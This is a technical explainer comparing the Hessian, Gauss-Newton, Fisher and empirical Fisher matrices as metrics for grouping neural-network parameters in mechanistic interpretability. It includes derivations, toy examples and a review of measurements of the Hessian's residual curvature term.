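# Hessian, Gauss-Newton, Fisher and empirical Fisher as metrics for grouping a neural network's parameters

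## Grouping parameters by their effect on the output, and the four matrices used for it

A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, or weights, that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a dataset. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out what algorithm the trained network runs. Some researchers in the field look for the parts of that algorithm in the weights themselves, which they divide into parameter groups. A parameter group is a set of weights, or a direction or subspace in the space of all weights, treated as a single unit of the network's computation. What belongs in a group depends on how strongly, and on which inputs, a small change in the weights alters the network's output or its loss, the number that training reduces.

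Measuring how parameter changes affect the output requires a matrix that assigns a score to every small change. Researchers use the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix (which has a plain and a generalized version), the Fisher information and the empirical Fisher. All four are familiar from optimization, the study of how to train models efficiently. Even in that field, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, found considerable vagueness about how the four relate.

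### Why look in the weights, and why distance between weights misleads

Most interpretability work studies activations, the intermediate values a network computes between input and output. The usual method fits simple functions to the step from one layer's activations to the next. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) objects that these functions differ in form from the network's own, which makes it hard to connect the resulting explanation to the network's weights and nonlinearities. According to the paper, this makes it hard to edit a model's weights with predictable results, or to predict how the model will behave on data unlike the data studied. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) similarly argues that activations show which features a network extracts but little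 about how it extracts them. The two papers share two authors, so this is closer to one group's view than to two independent findings.

Networks do not seem to use all their parameters on every input, which gives researchers hope of finding separate mechanisms in the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues describe two ways in which this happens. Some weights respond only to activation patterns orthogonal to the ones the current input produces, so they multiply those activations to zero. Other weights feed a ReLU that outputs zero on this input because the value it receives is not positive. Weights that the network uses together on some inputs and leaves idle together on others are candidates for one mechanism.

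A network's parameters form one long vector that is not already divided into groups. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that even a single weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone do not determine which pieces the model uses.

Distance between weight vectors does not help much either, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attention head, the component that moves information between positions in a language model's text. Two of the head's matrices, W_V and W_O, affect the output only through their product, so both can change a great deal without affecting the output, provided their product stays the same. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues,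 2026) gives the example of a ReLU unit, where multiplying the incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing the outgoing weights by that number leaves the network's function unchanged.

Two changes of equal length in weight space can affect a network's output very differently. For example, suppose a network with two weights has output w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), where both weights equal 1 and the input x is always positive. Raising both weights by 0.1 increases the output by 21%, while raising w₁ by 0.1 and lowering w₂ by 0.1 reduces it by 1%.

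### The quadratic score and the groups built on it

Let θ be the vector of all P parameters and d a small change to it. The quadratic score of d is dᵀAd, where A is a symmetric P × P matrix that determines what the score measures. If A is the identity matrix, the score is the squared length of d, so it measures raw weight distance.

The usual source for A is a Taylor expansion. For a loss L with gradient g and matrix of second derivatives H,

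L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd.

At a minimum of L, the gradient is zero and the first remaining term is quadratic. However, trained networks are often not at a minimum of their training loss, and two networks can reach the same training loss with different functions. To avoid both problems, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a behavioural loss in 2024, which measures how far a changed network's outputs are from the original network's outputs, without using labels. Matveev and colleagues use half the squared distance between the two outputs, averaged over a set of inputs. This loss is zero at the original weights, which is its minimum, so the gradient term disappears.

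An eigenvector of A is a direction that A stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Because A is symmetric, it has P eigenvectors at right angles to one another. The score of any change d is the sum, over these eigenvectors, of the eigenvalue times the squared component of d along the eigenvector. A step of length one along an eigenvector therefore has a score equal to the eigenvalue, so these directions can be ranked by their eigenvalues.

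In the two-weight network, suppose the inputs have a mean square of 1. The Hessian of the behavioural loss is then a 2×2 matrix of ones. Its eigenvectors are the direction in which both weights increase equally, with eigenvalue 2, and the direction in which one increases as much as the other decreases, with eigenvalue 0. For the change (0.1, 0.1), half the score is 0.02 and the true behavioural loss is 0.022. For (0.1, −0.1), the score is 0 and the true loss is 0.00005.

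A small step along a direction with eigenvalue zero has no effect to leading order. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a statistical interpretation of this for the Fisher information. The directions with large eigenvalues are the combinations of parameters that the data determine most precisely, and no data can distinguish, to first order, between two nearby models that differ along a direction with eigenvalue zero.

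Researchers can use such scores to find a leading subspace by averaging A over a dataset, computing its eigenvectors, and keeping those with the largest eigenvalues. Matveev and colleagues count how many eigenvectors they must keep to recover a trained network's performance. They trained "student" networks of increasing width to imitate a fixed "teacher" with ten hidden units. Each neuron added to a student added 21 parameters. The count rose by 10.8 directions per added neuron up to the teacher's width, but by only 1.7 beyond it, so most of the later parameters added directions that hardly affected performance. Researchers also sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue and examine what those at each end of the list do. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) does this within individual weight matrices and finds that the components with the smallest eigenvalues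 tend to be those involved in reproducing memorized training data word for word.

The second kind of group is the sparse component. The aim is to find a set of directions of which only a few matter on any one input, so that each direction matters on its own set of inputs. Chrisman and colleagues take the difference between a network's output on one input and its output on another, randomly chosen input. They compute the gradient of this difference with respect to the weights, and learn a set of directions such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct each gradient. They tested this on a small network that represents five features in two hidden dimensions. The method found five directions, one per feature, and moving the weights along any of them mainly changed the outputs for inputs that contained its feature. The reconstruction error was 19%, which they attributed to interference between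 features that occur together. They also mention an earlier method by Matena and Raffel that extracts directions from Fisher matrices computed one input at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for sparse components when they decomposed a language model of 67 million parameters in 2026. They test a component by removing part or all of it and checking the output, which is a larger intervention than a quadratic score describes.

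The remaining kind of grouping involves computing a gradient for each input, clustering the inputs whose gradients point in similar directions, and taking the direction or directions that each cluster shares as a parameter group. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, studied a version in which the clusters are the classes of an image dataset. He traced the few eigenvalues that are far larger than the rest to averages of gradients over those classes. The directions shared by clusters can therefore overlap considerably with the leading subspaces.

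### Logits, softmax and the Jacobian

To define the matrices, we consider a classifier with C classes or a language model with a vocabulary of C tokens (words and word fragments). For the language model, each position in a text counts as one example, with the text so far as the input and the next token as the label.

For an input x the network computes C raw numbers, the logits, which form a vector z. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

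pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The label y is a vector with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the logits is p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities.

For one input, the Jacobian J is the C × P matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to all parameters. A small parameter change d changes the logits by approximately Jd. Multiplying by Jᵀ converts a gradient with respect to the logits into a gradient with respect to the parameters, so the parameter gradient of the cross-entropy loss on one example is Jᵀ(p − y), as Papyan writes it.

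### The matrices

The Gauss-Newton matrices, the Fisher and the empirical Fisher all have the form

A = average over examples of JᵀMJ,

where M, the output metric, is a matrix with C rows and C columns. The score of d is then the average of (Jd)ᵀM(Jd). J translates the parameter change into a change in the logits, and M determines how much that change counts. The network's weights enter through J in the same way every time. Only M differs.

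If M is the identity, the result is the plain Gauss-Newton matrix, the average of JᵀJ, which is named after an algorithm for least-squares problems. Matveev and colleagues derive it by differentiating their behavioural loss twice. This gives the average of JᵀJ plus terms that are each multiplied by the difference between the changed and original outputs, which is zero at the original weights. They trained their networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with cross-entropy but computed the behavioural loss on the logits, so the output metric is the identity there too. Bushnaq and colleagues had defined the loss in 2024 without the factor of one half. Omitting this factor doubles every score but does not change the eigenvectors.

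The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, or GGN, has as its M the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. For cross-entropy one can work it out in a line. The loss is log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) minus the logit of the correct class. The label appears only in the subtracted term, which is linear, so it disappears on the second differentiation, and what remains is

M = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a logit change v = Jd, the quantity vᵀMv is the variance of vᵢ when one draws the class i with probability pᵢ. Kunstner and colleagues warn that a GGN depends on where one cuts the computation into an inner and an outer function, and that different cuts give different matrices. The standard cut for a classifier, and the one meant by "the GGN" without further comment, is at the logits.

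The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, H, is the matrix of all its second derivatives with respect to the parameters. The gradient on one example is a sum over classes of (pᵢ − yᵢ) times the gradient of zᵢ, and both factors depend on θ. Differentiating the factor pᵢ − yᵢ gives JᵀMJ with the M of the GGN. Differentiating the gradient of zᵢ gives the second derivatives of the logits. Hence

H = GGN + R, where R = average over examples of Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∇²zᵢ.

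The residual term R contains the curvature of the logits, so it does not have the form JᵀMJ. It is zero when the logits depend linearly on the parameters or the predictions match the labels exactly.

The Fisher information, F, is the average of ggᵀ over inputs and labels, where each label is drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities and g is the gradient of that label's log-probability. Since g equals Jᵀ(p − y) up to sign, the M for F is the average of (p − y)(p − y)ᵀ over labels drawn from p. This equals diag(p) − ppᵀ, the same M as for the GGN of the cross-entropy loss. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) also describes F as the Hessian of the loss averaged over labels drawn from the model instead of the dataset's labels.

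The empirical Fisher (EF) uses the same outer product, but with the label from the dataset instead of one drawn from the model's predicted distribution. It does not average over labels, so M is (p − y)(p − y)ᵀ.

"Empirical Fisher" can refer to either F or EF. Kunstner and colleagues note that researchers close to statistics use it for F when the inputs come from a dataset, while much of machine learning uses it for EF. *Under the Influence* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how training examples influence a model, calls F the "true" Fisher to distinguish it from EF.

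To see how the output metrics differ on a single input, suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a parameter change raises the second logit by one and lowers the third by one. The change scores 2 with the identity as M and 0.29 with diag(p) − ppᵀ. With (p − y)(p − y)ᵀ, it scores 0.01 if the correct class is the first, 0.81 if it is the second and 1.21 if it is the third. The average of these three scores, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 1.21 = 0.29, which is the score under the Fisher.

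| Matrix | Output metric M | What the score of a change d measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, H | that of the GGN, with R added to JᵀMJ | twice the second-order part of the change in the loss |
| Plain Gauss-Newton | identity | the average squared change in the logits |
| GGN of the cross-entropy loss, and Fisher, F | diag(p) − ppᵀ | the change in the predicted distribution |
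| Empirical Fisher, EF | (p − y)(p − y)ᵀ | the spread of the examples' loss gradients along d |

The Fisher score measures the change in the predicted distribution. Half the score is, to leading order, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and changed predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested in 2024 that this divergence may suit language models better than squared distance as a behavioural loss. Using it gives the Fisher, whereas using squared distance on the logits gives plain Gauss-Newton. The EF score is the average, over examples, of the squared first-order change in each example's loss. This measures the spread of the gradients around zero rather than around their mean, so Kunstner and colleagues split the EF into the covariance of the gradients and the outer product of the mean gradient with itself.

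Each of these matrices is an average over inputs, so it can hide which inputs a direction matters for. A direction that changes the output slightly on every input can have the same score as one that changes it a lot on one input in a hundred. Methods that look for sparse components or clusters therefore use per-example matrices, which are the same matrices computed for one input before averaging. For one input, JᵀMJ has rank at most C for plain Gauss-Newton, C − 1 for the Fisher and 1 for the empirical Fisher, whose single direction is the gradient of the loss on that example.

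The same counting argument applies to the averaged matrices. Matveev and colleagues computed their matrix for MNIST on 10,000 images with ten logits each, which allows at most 100,000 directions with a nonzero score. Their widest network had 152,970 parameters, so at least 52,970 directions had to score zero on those images, regardless of what the network had learned.

Nobody writes these matrices out in full for a large model, because even for a language model of 67 million parameters, one of them would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries. Matveev and colleagues avoid storing the matrix by computing its leading eigenvectors from repeated products of J and Jᵀ with vectors. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* uses K-FAC, which approximates a layer's block of the Fisher as the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one built from the layer's input activations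 and the other from the gradients at its output. The Kronecker product multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.

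## Hessian and Gauss-Newton: the curvature term that separates them

The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, H, equals the GGN plus the residual term R, so any difference between the groups produced by H and by the GGN comes from R. The effect of R depends on how far the network's predictions are from the labels and on how its weights interact. The residual term of a behavioural loss is zero at the original weights, so what follows concerns only losses computed with labels.

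### Reading R one entry at a time

Let a and b be two of the network's parameters and ℓ the loss on one example. The entry of the Hessian for a and b is then the sum of two parts:

∂²ℓ/∂a∂b = Σᵢⱼ (∂²ℓ/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ)(∂zᵢ/∂a)(∂zⱼ/∂b) + Σᵢ (∂ℓ/∂zᵢ)(∂²zᵢ/∂a∂b).

The first sum is an entry of JᵀMJ, and the second is an entry of R before averaging over examples.

The first sum contains only first derivatives of the logits. Kunstner and colleagues show that the GGN is the exact Hessian of a simplified loss that replaces the network with its linear approximation around the current weights. R is the part of the full Hessian that this approximation omits.

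Each term of the second sum multiplies ∂ℓ/∂zᵢ, which for cross-entropy is the error pᵢ − yᵢ, by the interaction ∂²zᵢ/∂a∂b. This interaction measures how much a change in b alters the effect of a on logit i. An entry of R can therefore be large only if the two parameters interact and the network makes errors on the logits they influence.

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) describes the GGN's entries between two sets of parameters as a measure of how similarly the two sets move the outputs. For example, suppose one network has output z = a + b and another has output z = a × b, both weights equal 1 in each network, and the loss is half the squared error. The Jacobian is (1, 1) in both, so the two networks have the same GGN. But the weights act in parallel in the first network and in sequence in the second, like weights in successive layers. Only the second derivative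 ∂²z/∂a∂b, which is 0 in the first network and 1 in the second, distinguishes them.

Someone looking for mechanisms would have more reason to group two weights that act in sequence than two that only affect the same output, so R contains useful information that the GGN lacks. But R multiplies that information by the error, so if both networks fit their targets exactly, R is zero in both and H is the same for both.

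### How large R can be

Kunstner and colleagues bound R by assuming that no logit curves too sharply. Suppose that for every logit and every example, the eigenvalues of the logit's matrix of second derivatives lie between −β and β. Write ‖R‖ for the largest absolute eigenvalue of R. The triangle inequality then gives

‖R‖ ≤ β × average over examples of Σᵢ |pᵢ − yᵢ|.

Their printed statement squares the norm on the left, but their proof bounds the norm itself. The squared version cannot hold in general because they use sums over examples instead of averages, so duplicating every example would double the right side and quadruple the left.

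For cross-entropy, the absolute errors on one example sum to twice the probability the model gives to wrong classes. A classifier that gives the correct class an average probability of 0.9 therefore has ‖R‖ ≤ 0.2β, and a language model that gives the correct next token an average probability of 0.4 has ‖R‖ ≤ 1.2β. Since β is generally unknown for a real network, the bound is more useful for showing what R depends on than for estimating its size.

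A bound on R also limits how much the eigenvalues of H and the GGN can differ. By Weyl's inequality, the k-th largest eigenvalues of the two matrices differ by at most ‖R‖. Eigenvalues much larger than ‖R‖ are therefore nearly the same in both. The leading subspaces are also similar if a gap much wider than ‖R‖ separates the leading eigenvalues from the rest. Among directions with small eigenvalues, R can easily change the order, including which directions appear to have no effect.

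### When R is zero

R is zero if the network fits every example exactly or if its logits are linear in the parameters. Hong and colleagues note that the logits of very wide networks can be close to linear. Under the assumptions of neural tangent kernel theory, which describes how such networks train, the logits stay approximately linear in the weights throughout training.

R also averages to zero if the labels follow the model's own predicted distribution. Suppose a language model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5 after a certain text, and each token follows that text half the time. The error on the first token's logit is −0.5 when that token comes next and 0.5 when the other one does. The second derivatives of the logits don't depend on which token comes next, so the two contributions to R cancel. The loss is still 0.69, the lowest any model could achieve here.

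Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, applies the same condition, which statisticians call a well-specified model, to a ReLU network that classifies points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds. Even the best classifier gets about 8% of these points wrong, but when the network computes that classifier, the Hessian of its expected loss still equals the Gauss-Newton matrix.

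This matters for language models, which cannot fit every example because the next token is often uncertain. The bound above would allow a large R for such a model, but it sums absolute errors and so ignores cancellation. How much the errors cancel depends on how well the model's probabilities match the true next-token frequencies for each text. The argument for cancellation is weaker on training text, because training has adjusted the model to those particular tokens and the errors are no longer independent draws.

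The cancellation also occurs only in the average. If the text in the example appeared 100 times, the average error on the first token's logit would typically still be about 0.05 in size. The error on a single occurrence is always 0.5 in size, so methods that use per-example matrices cannot rely on matched labels to remove R.

### ReLU networks: agreement within a layer

Hong and colleagues use the two-weight network from the previous section, with output u = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), to show which entries of R can be nonzero in a ReLU network. When w₁x is positive, u equals w₂w₁x, which is linear in each weight separately, so ∂²u/∂w₁² and ∂²u/∂w₂² are zero. Only the mixed derivative ∂²u/∂w₁∂w₂ = x remains.

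Let both weights and the input equal 1, let the loss be half the squared error, and write e for the output minus the target. Then

GGN = [1, 1; 1, 1], R = [0, e; e, 0], H = [1, 1 + e; 1 + e, 1],

where a semicolon separates the rows. The two weights are in different layers, and R changes only the entries that connect them.

The same is true of deeper networks made of linear layers and ReLUs. If the other layers are held fixed and no unit switches on or off, the logits are linear in the weights of any one layer, so every entry of R that pairs two weights in the same layer is zero. Hong and colleagues call such a matrix "block-hollow". H and the GGN therefore give the same score to any change confined to one layer, and any method that looks for groups within single layers will find the same groups with either matrix.

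H and the GGN can disagree about groups that span layers. If a change has a part d₁ in one layer and a part d₂ in another, R adds 2d₁ᵀR₁₂d₂ to its score, where R₁₂ is the block of R that connects the two layers. This term changes sign when d₂ does. So if H scores a change that strengthens both parts of a group higher than the GGN does, it scores the change that strengthens the first part and weakens the second lower than the GGN does, by the same amount.

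The diagonal of R is also zero in such a network, so the eigenvalues of R sum to zero. Unless R is zero, it has both positive and negative eigenvalues.

These results describe the curvature away from the kinks where a ReLU switches on or off. Arjevani gives an example of curvature they miss. Let x follow a standard normal distribution, and consider the average of ReLU(x − w) over x. For almost every x, the second derivative with respect to w is zero, so automatic differentiation returns zero for the average too. The true second derivative of the average is the normal density at w, which is 0.40 at w = 0, because moving w switches the ReLU on or off for some inputs and so changes the slope of the average. Within-layer zeros in a computed Hessian may therefore be wrong for the expected loss. This matters most for grouping if a weight change is large enough to switch units on or off for many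 inputs.

### Attention, normalization and smooth activations

Most transformers lack the structure that makes R block-hollow, partly because of their activation function. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, derive R for a fully connected network and find that every within-layer term contains the second derivative of the activation function. This derivative is zero for ReLU away from the kink, but not for GELU, a smooth alternative that many transformers use.

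They also study a family of activation functions that goes from GELU to ReLU as a parameter β increases (unrelated to the β in the bound). The second derivative is large only for inputs within about 1/β of zero. As β grows, this range narrows and the second derivative within it gets larger, while its integral stays the same. On this account, ReLU concentrates the within-layer curvature at the kinks, where a computation at one point almost always misses it.

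Attention is another exception. An attention head computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the queries Q, keys K and values V are each a weight matrix times the head's input, and d is the width of the queries and keys. The output is linear in V. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, identify two sources of second derivatives between queries and keys: the product QKᵀ and the curvature of the softmax. Because the softmax is curved, two weights within the query matrix can also interact. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh caution that these second-derivative terms can still cancel at a particular setting of the weights.

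The paper also shows that normalization layers, which rescale activations to a fixed mean and variance, can contribute curvature in an otherwise piecewise-linear network. This affects earlier layers too, because the logits are not linear in a linear layer's weights if its output passes through any smooth nonlinear operation on the way to the logits. Nearly every weight matrix in a transformer is followed by a normalization or attention step. H and the GGN can therefore disagree even about groups inside a single weight matrix, which are the kind *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* looks for.

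### Negative curvature

For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, (Jd)ᵀM(Jd) is never negative, so the GGN never gives a negative score, but H can. In the two-weight example with a target of 0.5, the error e is 0.5. In the direction where both weights rise together, H has eigenvalue 2.5 and the GGN has 2. In the direction where one rises as the other falls, H has −0.5 and the GGN has 0.

A matrix that gives negative scores is not a metric, because a squared length cannot be negative. H has no negative eigenvalues at a minimum of the loss, but trained networks are usually not exactly at one. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, found that negative eigenvalues remained even after training appeared to have stalled, although their magnitudes were much smaller than those of the largest positive ones.

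This is a practical problem for grouping because a GGN score of zero means that, to first order, the change affects no prediction on any example, while a score of zero under H may only mean that positive and negative curvature cancel. In the example, raising w₁ by 0.1 and lowering w₂ by 0.038 scores nearly zero under H but raises the output by about 6%. Sorting H's eigenvalues also places the most negative ones below those of directions that do nothing. Sorting by absolute value avoids this, but it mixes directions that raise the loss with directions that lower it.

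The sign of the curvature can depend on the labels even when the network's computation stays the same. In the example, moving along (1, −1) raises w₁ by s and lowers w₂ by s, which changes the output from 1 to 1 − s². The curvature in this direction is negative if the target is 0.5, because the step reduces the loss, zero if the target is 1, and positive if the target is 1.5.

Curvature in H can also come from moving in a straight line. The network computes the same function at every point on the curve where w₁ and w₂ are positive and their product is 1. The direction (1, −1) is tangent to this curve at the current weights, so a straight step in that direction leaves the curve. A step along the curve would leave the loss unchanged, because the gradient's contribution would exactly cancel that of H. Away from a minimum, H can therefore have curvature in a direction along which the weights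 could move without changing the function.

Dauphin and colleagues associate the GGN with exploiting the linear structure the network already has, and R with exploring a switch to a region where different neurons are active. On this reading, a group with negative curvature might represent a change that would improve the network but that training has not made. Finding such a group would help us understand training, but the group would not be a mechanism that the network currently uses. We therefore think the GGN is the safer choice for describing the network as it is.

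### Measurements of R

The usual argument for ignoring R is that it becomes small late in training. Sagun and colleagues argued that, near a minimum, one can ignore R even if individual examples still have errors, as long as those errors are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the network's output. Strictly, the average error must also be zero, which holds at a minimum if the output layer has biases. Matched labels would satisfy both conditions, but in general the lack of correlation is an assumption.

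They also trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 ReLU units on data from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters, with one class per cluster. The number of large eigenvalues of the full Hessian equaled the number of classes, as they had predicted from the GGN alone. This is decent evidence that R does not add or remove leading directions in such networks, but much weaker evidence about the small eigenvalues.

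Bolshim and Kugaevskikh measure the residual with a ratio they call the GN-Gap. For a pair of layers, they divide the size of the residual block by the size of the Gauss-Newton block, where size is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A gap of 1 means the two blocks are equally large.

They trained fully connected networks of depth 6 and width 64 on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds per setting. They computed the exact blocks on 16 images and divided the total size of the residual blocks by that of the Gauss-Newton blocks. The table gives the results for ReLU and three smooth activation functions, with and without LayerNorm.

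| Activation | GN-Gap with LayerNorm, before training | GN-Gap with LayerNorm, after training | GN-Gap without LayerNorm, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.62 | 0.20 | below 0.0000001 |
| Softplus | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| SiLU | 1.97 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| GELU | 2.30 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

With LayerNorm, the gap fell during training for every activation function, as expected if it depends on the errors. It was still far from negligible at the end, when the residual for GELU was about half as large as the Gauss-Newton part. But these networks reached only 51% to 53% accuracy, so they still made many errors, and a network that fits its data better might have a much smaller residual. The last column is harder to interpret because, without LayerNorm, the networks with smooth activations barely learned. They reached at most 12% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%.

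A bigger limitation is that these blocks do not describe changes to the weights. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh differentiate the loss with respect to small additions to each layer's output, and they warn that a zero residual there does not imply a zero R for the parameters. In the two-weight network, for example, adding something to the hidden unit's output changes u linearly, so that residual is zero, but the entry of R that connects w₁ and w₂ is e. The near-zero value for ReLU therefore does not show whether R is small for groups of weights that span layers.

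The same paper reports an experiment on parallel and sequential structure that measured the gap between the last layers of two parallel branches. When the network added the branches together before a linear output layer, the gap was about 0.0000001, even with the smooth activation SiLU. When it combined them in a further layer with SiLU, the gap was 1.33 before training and 0.08 after. This fits the earlier example, in which the residual depends on whether two parts interact rather than on whether they affect the same output.

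They found the largest gap between the queries and keys of a single attention head with 785 parameters, trained on an artificial regression task. The gap was 57.5 before training and 69.3 after, with a standard deviation of 20.1 across seeds. The Gauss-Newton part made up less than 2% of the block, so it left out nearly all of the curvature for this pair. A ReLU network of similar size again had a gap close to zero.

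We are cautious about applying this number to language models. The attention model fitted its task badly, with a mean squared error of 0.57 on targets whose variance was 1, and larger errors make R larger. A small Gauss-Newton block can also make the ratio high. The current version of the paper, a correction that withdraws its earlier claims of novelty, reports archived figures for this experiment rather than rerunning it. Still, the result suggests that queries and keys are the first thing to check before dropping R in a transformer.

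Arjevani compares the matrices through their eigenvalues. In trained networks, many eigenvalues tend to cluster near zero and a few are much larger, which he traces to symmetries in the network and the data. In the example with two Gaussian clouds, a three-layer ReLU network with 18 parameters has 12 zero eigenvalues at the minima he analyses. He concludes that the same mechanism shapes the spectra of the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Fisher in qualitatively the same way.

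His analysis also shows that some zero eigenvalues of H do not come from the GGN. In a regression problem with d inputs and d ReLU units in each hidden layer, H has at least d(d − 1) zero eigenvalues at almost every point of an open region of weight space, including points where R is not negligible. Replacing ReLU with GELU removes these zero eigenvalues.

Similar eigenvalues do not guarantee similar groups, because a group consists of directions. Suppose the two-weight network has w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1, an input of 1 and a target of 1. The GGN has eigenvalues 5 and 0, and H has 5.85 and −0.85, so both matrices have one large eigenvalue and one small one. But their leading directions, (1, 2) for the GGN and (1, 1.62) for H, are about 5 degrees apart. This angle is small, but it could be larger in another case where the eigenvalues are similar.

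### Evidence that R carries information

Dauphin and colleagues make the strongest experimental case against ignoring R. They trained image classifiers with a gradient penalty, which adds a multiple of the loss gradient's length to the loss. Reducing this penalty requires multiplying H by the gradient, so R directly affects training. On ImageNet, ReLU and GELU networks both reached 76.8% accuracy without the penalty. As the penalty strength rose to 0.1, the GELU networks improved and the ReLU networks got worse.

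Some other difference between the two functions could have caused this, so they changed only the second derivative that the software used. They gave ReLU an artificial second derivative, a narrow bump around zero, and left its output and first derivative unchanged. With the penalty, the modified ReLU networks nearly matched the GELU ones. When they set GELU's second derivative to zero, the GELU networks did about as badly as the unmodified ReLU ones. The GGN does not contain the activation function's second derivative, so the difference must come from R. We find this convincing evidence that R affects training.

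In another experiment, penalizing the sum of the GGN's eigenvalues raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6%, while penalizing the sum of H's eigenvalues helped little. This comparison is less clean because the two penalties use different random estimates, each from a single sample, and one may be noisier than the other. But using a second sample for the Hessian penalty did not change the result.

Both experiments concern how a network learns, not which weights work together after training. The authors acknowledge that R does not usually produce large eigenvalues and that it vanishes when the network fits its data. For grouping a trained network's parameters, we therefore expect R to matter least for the leading subspace and most for directions with small eigenvalues, groups that span layers, and the query and key weights of attention heads.

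## Gauss-Newton and Fisher: which change in the output counts

Dropping the residual term R leaves the average of JᵀMJ, so the only remaining choice is the output metric M. For a network trained with cross-entropy, the GGN and the Fisher both use M = diag(p) − ppᵀ, so the practical choice is between that and the identity. The first measures changes in the predicted probabilities, while the identity measures changes in the logits. These can differ greatly, especially when the network is confident.

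### Why the GGN and the Fisher coincide

The equality for softmax is a special case of a result that Kunstner and colleagues prove and credit to Martens. The result holds when the loss is the negative log-probability of the label and the network's outputs z are the natural parameters of an exponential family. This means that the log-probability has the form

log p(y | z) = zᵀT(y) − A(z) + log h(y),

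where T and h depend only on the label, and A(z) makes the probabilities sum to 1. For softmax, T(y) is the label vector y, A(z) is log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and h(y) is 1.

The proof starts from the fact that the probabilities sum to 1 for every z, so the second derivative of their sum is zero. Writing this in terms of log-probabilities gives

E[∇log p ∇log pᵀ] = −E[∇² log p],

where the derivatives are with respect to z and E averages over labels drawn from the model. The left side is the M of the Fisher. In an exponential family the label appears only in a term that is linear in z, so −∇² log p equals ∇²A(z) for every label, and averaging over labels changes nothing. The right side is therefore the M of the GGN, whichever label the dataset contains.

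Half the squared error is the negative log-probability under a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 centred on the network's output. M is the identity for this loss, so the plain Gauss-Newton matrix is also a Fisher matrix, but for this Gaussian model of the output instead of the softmax one. Matveev and colleagues interpret their matrix this way, but note that the Gaussian model is not the only possible one and does not describe how real data arise. One argument for the softmax version is that a language model's users see tokens drawn from the softmax distribution, not logits with Gaussian noise.

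The GGN and the Fisher differ for the quartic loss ¼(z − y)⁴, which *Error whitening* (Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues, 2026) uses in a regression experiment. The GGN's M is 3(z − y)², which depends on the label. It is 0.03 for an error of 0.1 and 12 for an error of 2. If we treat the loss as the negative log-probability of a distribution, up to a constant, the Fisher's M is about 2.03 for every example. The Fisher therefore ranks parameter changes exactly as the plain matrix does, while the GGN gives most weight to the examples the network fits worst. The hinge loss, another loss for classifiers, has zero second derivative with respect to the output almost everywhere, so the GGN gives every change a score of zero.

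### The Fisher score as a change in predictions

A short derivation shows why half the Fisher score approximates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Let p be the original predictions and q the predictions after the logits change by v. For softmax, log pᵢ = zᵢ − A(z), so

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ(log pᵢ − log qᵢ) = A(z + v) − A(z) − pᵀv.

The first derivative of A is p and its second derivative is diag(p) − ppᵀ. In the Taylor expansion of A(z + v), the first-order term pᵀv cancels, which leaves

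KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v.

Substituting v ≈ Jd and averaging over inputs gives ½ dᵀFd. The approximation ignores the curvature of the logits, which affects the divergence only at third order in d. Swapping p and q also leaves the second-order term unchanged.

The approximation is accurate for small changes. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, raising the second logit by 0.1 and lowering the third by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.001452, and half the Fisher score is 0.00145. Matena and Raffel (2023) use the same expansion for one input at a time in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*. They argue that a parameter change affects the predictions on an input only if it disturbs something the model uses to process that input, so the Fisher matrix for that input should reflect what the model used.

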